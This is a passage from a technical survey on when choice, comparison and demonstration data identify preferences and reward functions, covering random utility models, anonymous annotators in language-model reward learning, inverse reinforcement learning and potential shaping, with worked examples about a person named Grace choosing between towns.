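In both groups, half the people put *a* first and half put *b* first, and half prefer *c* to *d*. Choices from a menu that includes *a* or *b* reveal nothing about how people rank *c* and *d*, because nobody would choose *c* or *d*. Choices from {*c*, *d*} reveal how many people prefer *c*, but not whether those people put *a* first. Even first choices from all menus drawn from four options provide only 17 independent frequencies, which is too few to determine the 23 independent shares in a distribution over the 24 possible rankings.

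A restaurant can treat the two groups as interchangeable when predicting how many people will order each dish from a new menu, but it needs to know which group it is serving if it has run out of *a* and *b* and wants to offer its regular *a* customers the dish they like next best.

### Conditions that restore a unique answer

One approach is to check whether the particular data allow only one distribution of rankings. Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) represents the data as flows through a graph, in which each ranking is a path. In Fishburn's example, two streams of people reach the point where *a* and *b* have been ranked, and two streams leave it. The data show the size of each stream but not which incoming stream feeds which outgoing one. The distribution is unique if the data have no such ambiguity. Turansick also shows that if the data identify which rankings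 occur in a group, they also identify the share of each.

Another approach is to assume in advance that some rankings never occur. If everyone's ranking is *abc*, *bca* or *cab*, pairwise comparisons alone reveal the three shares, because only people with the ranking *bca* pick *b* over *a*, only those with *abc* pick *a* over *c*, and only those with *cab* pick *c* over *b*. This is a small case of the "Latin square" that Chambers and Turansick (2025) discuss in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*. But they prove that the fraction of all rankings that such a model can allow quickly approaches zero as the number of options grows, so with many options the analyst has to rule out almost every ranking in advance.

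In 2024, Suleymanov proposed restricting the distribution instead. In his *branching-independent* models, once we know which options make up someone's top few, knowing the order of those options doesn't help us predict the order of the rest. In Fishburn's example, this means that a quarter of the people have each of the four rankings. Every set of frequencies that fits some random utility model fits exactly one branching-independent model. Analysts can therefore use that model as a standard summary of the data, but the frequencies provide no evidence that the real group has this form.

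Choices between lotteries can identify the whole distribution of preferences without ruling out most preferences one by one. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, choice frequencies identify the distribution of utilities. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for money prizes. The same idea works for Clara's lotteries over nothing, a radio and a bicycle, if everyone's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for the bicycle. Suppose we offer people a choice between the radio and a 70% chance of the bicycle. The share who choose the lottery is the share for whom the radio's utility is below 0.7. We can find the whole distribution of the radio's utility by varying the 70%.

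With more prizes, similar comparisons reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities. A theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold shows that these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities. So the data show how many people like both radios and cameras, as well as how many like each.

This proof needs only pairwise comparisons because everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If half the people had exactly the opposite utilities of the other half, every comparison without a tie would split 50/50, whatever those utilities were.

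Real choices between lotteries often violate expected utility, so Lin asks under which alternatives the result still holds. It holds under disappointment aversion, in which people discount or overweight prizes better than the lottery's overall value. It fails for the wider class of *betweenness* preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries never be better or worse than both. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Choice frequencies can therefore fail to determine the distribution even when a model has few parameters.

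An earlier draft, Lin's *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), contains an example that works like Fishburn's. It uses two ways of ranking lotteries better than a middle prize and two ways of ranking those worse than it. In one group, half the people use the first way for both kinds of lottery and half use the second way for both. In the other group, everyone uses the first way for one kind and the second way for the other. Any menu reveals only one half of a person's ranking, so both groups produce the same choice frequencies. In a second example, a group's choices fit expected utility perfectly although no member maximises it. Lin suggests recording how the same people choose from several menus, and shows that in one three-prize model three pairs of lotteries are enough.

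Sometimes an analyst wants to know only what share of a group belongs to each of several known types. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study this problem using choices from a single menu. Suppose one type always chooses *x*, a second chooses *x* or *z* equally often, and a third chooses each of *x*, *y* and *z* a third of the time. In the group as a whole, 60% choose *x*, 10% choose *y* and 30% choose *z*. Only the third type ever chooses *y*, so it makes up 30% of the group. It accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points for *z*, and the second type accounts for the other 20. Because the second type chooses *z* half the time, it makes up 40% of the group. The remaining 30% belong to the first type.

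Kops and colleagues prove that such equations have a unique solution for almost all values of the choice probabilities if each type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses. If no such pairing exists, the equations never have a unique solution. A single pairwise question has only two options, so the answers to it can never determine the shares of three types.

### Anonymous annotators

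To learn a reward function for training, developers of language models often collect comparisons from many people, discard the names and fit one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers. The pooled answers generally do not follow such a model, even if each person's answers do.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons cannot identify which option has the higher average utility. For example, in one group, 75% of people prefer *a* by 1 and 25% prefer *b* by 5. In another, everyone prefers *a* by 0.2. Both groups pick *a* 55% of the time, but average utility is higher for *b* by 0.5 in the first group and for *a* by 0.2 in the second.

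The average is open to dispute because the Bradley-Terry model measures each person's utility relative to the noise in their own answers, so people who answer carefully count as caring more. Shirali and colleagues defend the average because the data do not determine the zero point of each person's utility, and under mild conditions only weighted averages give a ranking that does not depend on where those zero points are set. They accept that how much weight to give each person is a social and political question.

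They also prove that a single model trained on such data with direct preference optimisation, a common method, ranks the options by their *Borda count* if the data are unlimited. An option's Borda count is how often it beats an alternative drawn from the dataset, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developers included. In one example, one group values answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average value, 5. If A and B are equally common in the data, the model ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the data, but A first when C makes up 4%.

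Shirali and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real opinions by estimating utilities from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the model they used to turn survey answers into utilities, but they suggest that the problem can arise without unusual preferences.

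Richer data could solve the problem. Suppose one person from each of two groups answers every question. If the first prefers *a* by 1 and the second prefers *b* by 3, the odds that both choose *a* rather than both choosing *b* are e¹ × e⁻³ = e⁻². Unanimous votes for *b* are about seven times as common as unanimous votes for *a*, and we can calculate the sum of the two differences from this ratio. But this method uses only questions on which everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method in a broad class that trains the model directly must discard the other questions to reach the right answer.

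In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) want to recover the whole distribution of preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, choices on every pair split 50–50, however large the weights are.

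Asking each person to choose among three answers reveals the difference. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with lengths 0, 1 and 2, and that half the people have a weight of +1 on length and half have −1. Under the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry model, 37.8% choose the short answer, 24.5% the medium one and 37.8% the long one. If nobody cared about length, a third would choose each answer. Fewer people choose the medium answer because it is nobody's favourite, and its share falls as the two groups' preferences get stronger.

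Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper. One choice per person from three or more options identifies the distribution of people's weights if the features vary enough, those weights are unrelated to the options people see, and very large weights are rare enough. Many pairwise answers from each person would also identify it, but each person would have to answer more varied questions as the number of features grows.

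Their test used simulated people, including two groups with opposite personalities. With one three-way choice from each person, their method predicted 58% of the choices of each of these two groups, compared with 52% and 55% from pairwise choices. For a third group, it predicted 63% with three-way choices and 65% with pairwise choices. Models trained on the true group labels scored 71% to 77%. The theorem guarantees the right answer with unlimited data, but in this test the third option helped only modestly.

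### Repeated questions and an "undecided" option

Before looking for groups, an analyst may want to know whether a split reflects lasting disagreement. The analyst can either rely on an assumption or collect different data. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) takes the first approach, assuming that a few preferences and some mistakes produced the choices. It shows when an analyst can recover the number of preferences by keeping both that number and the number of unexplained choices small.

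Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which data would help. For a given question, let *m* be the probability that a person prefers the first answer minus the probability that she prefers the second. She may also be undecided, and if the form does not let her say so, she tosses a fair coin. Three quantities describe the group:

- μ, the average of *m*, measures the overall lean towards the first answer
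- τ, the variance of *m* between people, measures lasting disagreement
- α, the average probability of being undecided, measures hidden ties and other cases without a preference

The share of people who pick the first answer is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices identify μ. They do not identify τ or α unless everyone gives the same answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the same data. If 70% pick the first answer, μ is 0.4, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can be anything up to 0.84 − α. If exactly half pick it, all three extreme cases below are possible.

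| Cause of the 50% split | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person contradicts herself when asked again | "Undecided", if available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting division | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden ties | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions separate lasting division from the other two cases, and an "undecided" option separates hidden ties from the rest, so distinguishing all three requires both. Repeated questions also measure mixtures of these causes, because the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts herself is exactly τ/2. If two people disagree half the time but one person asked twice contradicts herself only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1, and most of the split is lasting. The share of people who choose "undecided" is α.

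Each cause calls for a different response. A developer might average out noise, build different versions of a model for groups that disagree, and ask a clearer question where many people are undecided. If the forced choices are the same in all three cases, no analysis of them can reliably show which response is needed.

The workshop paper tests its method only on synthetic data generated from its own proofs. Each simulated question had 512 anonymous answers, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an "undecided" option. The combined data reliably revealed which of three cases was present, while anonymous answers alone did little better than guessing. The paper's mathematical guarantee requires much more data. For one question from this simulation and a 5% risk of error, it requires about 36,000 anonymous answers, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with an "undecided" option.

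The formulas also assume that a person's first answer doesn't influence her second. People do change their answers when asked again, but they may also remember what they said and repeat it. A person who chose at random the first time would then seem to have a lasting preference, and τ would come out too high. A longer gap between the two questions might help, although her views could change in the meantime.

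Undecided people also don't always pick each answer equally often. If they tend to pick the answer listed first, as Ann did, even the estimate of μ is wrong. Developers can correct for this by showing the two answers in random order. An "undecided" option may also attract people who have a slight preference but don't want to think about it, which would make α too high.

Even when τ and α are accurate, their causes can be unclear. A high τ may mean that people hold different values or interpret the instructions differently. A high α may mean that people find the answers equally good, cannot compare them or refuse to judge.

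Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate lasting disagreement without asking anyone the same question twice. They take pairs of answers that the same person gave to different questions, train a model to predict both answers together, and use it to estimate how a person would answer the same question if asked twice. Developers only need to record who gave which answer, and some already do. For example, the MultiPref dataset, which *RE-PO* (2025) uses to estimate how reliable each annotator is, identifies the 227 people behind its comparisons.

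## Proofs about observed behaviour and the reward function behind it

The annotators in the previous section answered separate questions, and no answer changed what they could choose next. Most behaviour does affect later choices. Someone who moves to another town changes the options she will have afterwards, so she may do something she dislikes now for the sake of what follows. An observer who wants to know what she values has to separate what she enjoys from what she puts up with, using only her actions.

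### Rewards over time

The standard model of such behaviour is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of her rewards, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as one now. A *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

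Suppose Grace lives in town A or town B and decides every year whether to stay or move. She gets a reward of 1 for each year she stays in B and 0 for anything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, moving immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting a year first is worth 8.1, so her best policy is to move to B and stay there.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses this calculation, inferring the reward function from the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal behaviour. They also note that if an agent takes every action at least some of the time, one can learn both her policy and the transition probabilities from a long enough record.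 The proofs below therefore take both as known and show what they imply about the reward.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as follows. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

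(Pπ − P*a*)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the rewards of the states, and I is the identity matrix. P*a* contains the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, and Pπ contains those under the policy π. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each starting state if the agent follows π. So the condition requires that, in every state, the action π chooses leads to next states with an average total at least as high as any other action's.

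Let a year in A be worth *r*A to Grace and a year in B *r*B. If she follows her policy, her total is 10*r*B starting from B and *r*A + 9*r*B starting from A. Heading for B is optimal if 10*r*B ≥ *r*A + 9*r*B, which simplifies to *r*B ≥ *r*A. This is all we can infer from her behaviour. Rewards of 0 and 1 for A and B respectively fit, and so do 0 and 100, or −5 and −4.

Rewards of 0 and 0 fit too. If R is zero everywhere, the left side of the condition is zero whatever the matrices contain, so the condition holds as 0 ≥ 0. Any behaviour is then optimal, because the agent gets zero reward whatever she does.

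Ng and Russell suggested using rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two. One is to choose rewards that make the best action beat the next best by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. The other is to choose small rewards, ideally with none in most states. These rules pick out an informative candidate, but Grace's behaviour provides no evidence that her real rewards are large in one place and absent elsewhere.

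### Potential shaping

More changes go unnoticed if the reward may also depend on the action and the next state. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, called its *potential*, and replace R by

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this *potential shaping* leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. They also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make the agent behave worse in some environment.

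Here is what happens to Grace's rewards if A has a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10.

| What Grace does | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stays in B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Moves from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Grace should still move to B and stay there. From A she now gets 9 at once and nothing afterwards, instead of a stream of later rewards worth 9. If she left B and came back a year later, she would lose 10 and gain only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. But where she originally appeared to stay because she likes living in B, she now appears to like arriving there, feel nothing while she lives there, and stay because she would hate to leave.

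Shaping leaves the best plan unchanged because the potentials cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every plan that starts in B loses exactly 10.

Bonuses that do not come from a potential don't cancel. If Grace got the 9 for entering B but lost nothing for leaving, moving back and forth would be worth about 43 from B, compared with 10 for staying. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to such bonuses.

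### What different demonstrators reveal

Skalse and colleagues generalize these examples by treating a data source as a function *f* that maps each reward function R to the data *f*(R) it would produce. The *invariance partition* of *f* puts two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂). With unlimited data, we can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member it is. As with Ann's and Ben's rules, this ambiguity matters only if the group's members give different results for what we want to compute, such as the best policy.

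The size of the groups depends on how the demonstrator acts, and Skalse and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- An *optimal* demonstrator takes only actions that are best for her.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is her total if she takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she chooses. With two actions this is the Bradley-Terry model, with totals as utilities.
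- A *maximum-entropy* demonstrator maximises her rewards plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and allows for her own randomness in later steps.

Optimal demonstrators reveal the least. R₂ is in the same group as R₁ if we can find a number Ψ(*s*) for each state such that

E[R₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΨ(*s*′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are best under R₁. E stands for the average over the next state *s*′. In other words, we can choose a new total for every state as we please. The rewards for the best actions must then match those totals, and the rewards for all other actions can be anything that keeps them worse. A penalty of 3 for staying in A would not change what an optimal Grace does, and neither would a penalty of 300.

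This result assumes that the demonstrator takes each action tied for best at least some of the time. Under that assumption, Grace never stays in A because staying is strictly worse, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding. Without it, the zero reward fits any behaviour again.

A Boltzmann-rational Grace reveals more because she makes a mistake less often when it would lose her more value. In A, moving is worth 9 and staying 8.1, so with β = 1 she moves 71% of the time. In B, staying is worth 10 and leaving 8.1, so she stays 87% of the time. A penalty of 3 for staying in A would raise her chance of moving there from 71% to 98%, and an observer would notice. If he knows β, he would also notice if all her rewards doubled.

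He would not notice shaping, because it leaves the differences and percentages the same. With the shaped rewards, Grace's options in A are still worth 9 and 8.1, and those in B are worth 0 and −1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that neither potential shaping nor *redistribution* changes the behaviour of Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrators. Redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Even an observer who could see Grace's totals could not detect it.

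For maximum-entropy demonstrators whose reward depends only on the state and the action, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that fits:

R(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)].

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the observed probability of the action, λ is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability, and *v* is the total value of each state. We can choose any *v*, and each choice gives exactly one reward function. Grace has two actions in each of two states, so there are four unknown rewards, but the observer learns only two independent percentages. This leaves two numbers free, *v*(A) and *v*(B).

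Suppose we observe the same 71% and 87%, and set λ = 1 and *v* = 0. The formula then gives rewards of −0.34 for moving to B, −1.24 for staying in A, −0.14 for staying in B and −2.04 for leaving it. With these rewards, the future is worth the same wherever Grace is, so she can ignore it and still behave exactly as observed. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume the demonstrator never thinks ahead. The data are consistent with that assumption but don't support it.

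Real demonstrations are trajectories, which contain no information about places the demonstrator never goes. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators eventually try everything they can reach, so they leave only the rewards for unreachable transitions completely undetermined. But if Grace acts optimally and starts in B, she never visits A. The rewards in A could then be almost anything, as long as the reward for leaving B is low enough to keep her from going there.

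### A learned reward in a different environment

This ambiguity is harmless if we only want to compute the best policy for the environment in which we watched the demonstrator, because every reward function in the group leads to the same best policies there. But we often infer a reward to predict behaviour in new circumstances, where the ambiguity can matter. Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting. Lucas argued that people adapt their decisions when economic policy changes, so patterns in their past behaviour may not continue.

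Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward may also give no information about the best behaviour in the new environment. Suppose housing in B is scarce, and only half of Grace's attempts to move there succeed. Redistribution lets us add a reward of *x* for each success and −*x* for each failure. These cancel on average, so her behaviour is the same whatever *x* is. Then the town builds more houses, and 60% of attempts succeed. Each attempt now adds 0.6*x* − 0.4*x* = 0.2*x* to her reward on average. That is 100 if *x* is 500, but −100 if *x* is −500, in which case she should never try.

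The general theorem covers every action whose possible outcomes have different probabilities in the two environments, however small the difference. Whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. If many actions are affected, the prediction depends mostly on which of the fitting reward functions the learning method selects.

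This theorem requires that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, a successful attempt and a failed one must bring the same immediate reward, so redistribution is impossible. Skalse and colleagues warn that this restriction is an assumption about the person that may not be warranted. For example, Grace may be disappointed when she fails to get a house. We could represent her disappointment by adding a "turned down" state with its own reward, but an observer may have no data about that state.

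The restriction also makes shaping less safe. If every move succeeds, it makes no difference whether Grace gets the shaped reward of 9 for trying to move to B or for arriving there, so both versions fit her original behaviour. They lead to different behaviour if half of her attempts start to fail. If the 9 is for arriving, she should still settle in B, as Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees. If it is for trying, she should leave B as soon as she gets there so that she can try again, because leaving would be worth about 18 in total and staying for good would be worth nothing.

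### More environments, discount factors and experts

When two candidate reward functions predict different behaviour in a second environment, watching the person there will rule one of them out. Amin and Singh show how much ambiguity this can remove when an experimenter designs the environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and split the ambiguity into two parts.

*Representational* ambiguity never goes away, because the zero point and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, as they were for Clara's utilities. A constant reward also fits the results of any number of experiments, so Amin and Singh require their method to find the right answer only when the true reward isn't constant.

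All other ambiguity is *experimental*, and they prove that a logarithmic number of environments removes it if the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. An example with a third town, C, shows why so few may be enough. The reward for a year can be set at 0 in A and 1 in B, with C's reward somewhere in between. The experimenter lets Grace settle for good in either C or a town chosen by coin toss, A or B. If she picks C, its reward is at least 0.5. Each new environment can halve the interval that contains C's reward, as each new lottery did for the value of Clara's radio.

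Few experimenters can change the environment so freely. Amin and Singh prove that when environments must come from a fixed list, a greedy strategy that always picks the most informative one next is close to optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, mainly to generalise to new ones.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing a maximum-entropy demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to identify her reward function up to a constant, provided it is the same in both. A second discount factor helps because shaping potentials that cancel at 0.9 no longer cancel at 0.5. If we lower γ to 0.5 for the Boltzmann-rational Grace, she moves from A to B 62% of the time under the original rewards and 99% under the shaped ones.

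*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are too similar. Let *p* and *q* be their transition probabilities and γ and δ their discount factors. The reward remains ambiguous if there are potentials Φ and Ψ such that, for every state and action,

γE*p*[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*) = δE*q*[Ψ(*s*′)] − Ψ(*s*),

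unless both sides are just the same constant everywhere. Suppose the discount factor stays the same, and the only change is that some trips to town C now end in town D. Any potential that is equal at C and D satisfies the equation with Φ = Ψ, so the observer will never detect that shaping. The equations are linear, so an analyst who knows the transition probabilities can check for this problem before collecting any data.

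An observer who cannot put the same person in two settings may be able to watch several people instead. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. This method works only if the experts' reward functions are the same. If Grace and her brother Henry value B differently, an analyst may find that no reward function fits both of them or, worse, may find one that fits the behaviour of both but is not the true reward function of either.

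### Decisions that allow for every candidate

Sometimes no more data are available and the analyst still has to decide. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the decision whose worst possible result is least bad. If L(*r*, *x*) is the loss from decision *x* when the true reward is *r*, they choose the *x* that minimises

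max L(*r*, *x*) over all *r* that fit the data.

Suppose an analyst knows only that a year in C is worth between 0.5 and 0.75, and must state a number. If he says 0.625, he is wrong by at most 0.125, and any other number could be further off. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether the candidates are interchangeable, while uninformativeness also measures how much harm the differences between them could do. If it is too high, the analyst must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

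The approach needs limits on the possible rewards, because without them the worst case in the housing example would be infinitely bad. Lazzati and Metelli require rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which excludes that example's rewards of 500 and −500. The method also gives a far-fetched reward function as much influence as a plausible one, because it assigns no probabilities to them. When the task is to report a reward function, the safest answer may not fit the data. For example, if a year in C must be worth either 0 or 1, the safest estimate is 0.5, which is certainly wrong.

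### Goals and irrationality

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns her rewards into behaviour. Suppose he doesn't, and Grace stays in A year after year. Moving to B would give her a one-time reward of −5, and each year there would give her 1. With γ = 0.9, moving is worth −5 + 9 = 4, so a rational Grace would move. An observer who knows the reward for moving and assumes that Grace is rational wrongly concludes that a year in B is worth at most 5/9 to her, or about 0.56.

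But she may be procrastinating. Suppose she halves the usual weight of everything after the present. Moving now is then worth −5 + 4.5 = −0.5, so she stays. Moving next year looks worth half of 0.9 × 4, or 1.8, so she plans to move then. A year later she faces the same calculation and puts it off again.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even with a preference for simple explanations. An explanation of behaviour combines a reward function with a *behavioural model* that turns rewards into actions. At least three such explanations fit the behaviour of the first Grace, who moves to B and stays there.

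| Behavioural model | Reward for staying in B |
|---|---|
| She always does what is best for her | 1 |
| She always does what is worst for her | −1 |
| She does this whatever the rewards are | 0 |

The first two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, since minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative. So the remedies that worked against shaping do not help here. The two explanations also imply opposite things about what would be good for Grace.

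Choosing the simplest explanation, to avoid ones that seem contrived like the second and third, does not reliably find the correct one. We can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. Suppose the correct account of a real person's goals and biases takes a very long program, which predicts everything she does. We can add a few lines that assign a reward of 1 to whatever the program predicts and 0 to everything else, and declare her perfectly rational. The new explanation fits her behaviour just as well, treats every one of her mistakes as something she wanted, and is only a few lines longer. It may even be shorter, because a program that merely predicts her behaviour need not separate goals from biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result as showing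 that a learner who prefers joint simplicity will always face degenerate solutions of this kind.

The argument shows only that the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as the correct one, so a strict preference for the shortest program might still select the correct one. But the correct program would be shorter by a few lines at most, and translating all the programs into another programming language can change their relative lengths by about as much. Which explanation is selected could therefore depend on the choice of language.

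A more practical reply is to restrict the behavioural models in advance. Suppose the observer assumes that the Grace who stays in A is either rational or a procrastinator of the kind described above. He can then offer her a binding contract to move next year. A procrastinator signs, because the move looks worth 1.8 to her. A rational Grace who values a year in B at only 0.5 refuses, because moving would leave her worse off whenever she did it. The offer separates the two only because he has already ruled out the stranger explanations, which he cannot do from her behaviour alone.

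Psychology can supply some of those grounds. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research in which people discount the future hyperbolically, which can produce reversals like Grace's. They also cite earlier work that builds hyperbolic discounting or attitudes to risk into inverse reinforcement learning. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

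Skalse and Abate do not expect any behavioural model of people to be completely right, so they ask how wrong one can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. For each of the three standard demonstrators, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far real behaviour may depart from the model. The problem would be manageable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward, but it might be insurmountable in practice if they could cause large ones.

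How much an error matters also depends on the purpose. The observer who misses Grace's procrastination puts the value of a year in B at no more than 0.56 instead of 1, yet he correctly predicts that she will stay in A. His estimate is good enough for imitating her, but a program that used it to help her get what she wants would leave her in A. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, which Skalse and Abate cite, confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models become more realistic.

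## Proofs about comparisons of trajectories and of written responses

An observer who infers a person's goals from her behaviour has to assume something about how well she pursues them. He can avoid part of this problem by showing her two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. She need not be good at the task herself, and the behaviour can come from a machine. But he still has to assume something about how she compares the two.

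### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers usually assume that the judge adds up the discounted rewards in each trajectory to get its *return*, then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with returns as utilities. As before, β measures how reliably she chooses. A learning program looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, then trains an agent to maximise it.

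Suppose Grace compares two one-year clips of her life, with β = 1. In the first, she stays in B and gets a reward of 1. In the second, she moves from A to B and gets a reward of 0. She picks the first clip 73% of the time. Under the shaped rewards from the previous section, the clips are worth 0 and 9, so she would almost always pick the second. Comparing clips therefore exposes shaping that her own behaviour in the two towns could never reveal.

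Skalse and colleagues prove what different kinds of comparison leave undetermined. They assume unlimited data and a known environment, discount factor and β. A *fragment* is a finite stretch of behaviour of any length. A whole trajectory begins in a possible starting state and continues forever, if necessary by staying in a final state with zero reward.

| Data | Theorem | What stays undetermined |
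|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | 3.7 | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | 3.8 | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | 3.9 | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | 3.10 | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, also any change that keeps zero at zero and single-step rewards in the same order |
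| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | 3.11 | At least everything in the row for 3.9 and the scale; sometimes more |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | 3.12 | Exactly everything in the row for 3.9 and the scale |

Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined than comparisons of fragments do, because shaping changes a whole trajectory's return only by the potential of its starting state. If every trajectory starts in A, all the returns change by the same amount and the comparisons stay the same. If some start in B, Grace's potentials of 0 for A and 10 for B can affect the comparisons. Before shaping, starting in B and staying there was worth 10, and starting in A and moving immediately was worth 9. After shaping, they are worth 0 and 9, which reverses her preference.

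### Why mistakes help

How often a judge makes mistakes shows how far apart two returns, G₁ and G₂, are, just as Emma's mistakes showed how strongly she preferred one dish to another. Lazzati and Metelli express each kind of comparison as a constraint on the reward function. A definite answer gives the inequality G₁ ≥ G₂. A known choice frequency gives an equation in which G₁ − G₂ equals the logarithm of the odds divided by β.

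Skalse and colleagues use such equations to prove Theorem 3.8. They compare a single step with a fragment of length zero, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If P is the probability that the judge prefers the step, its reward is

R = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

If Grace prefers a year in B to no year at all 73.1% of the time, and β = 1, that year has a reward of 1. The same calculation gives the reward for every other possible step, so it determines the whole reward function.

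If the judge never makes mistakes, the comparisons may not even identify the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Gambling is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. The judge gives the same rankings in both cases, with winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. Lotteries help because she could then compare the gamble itself with the safe option to show which policy is better.

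The frequency of her mistakes would also settle it in theory. With β = 1, she would choose the safe outcome over winning in about one in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and in about one in 8,100 if it is 9. Few datasets are large enough to measure such rare mistakes directly, although comparisons with outcomes of intermediate value would help.

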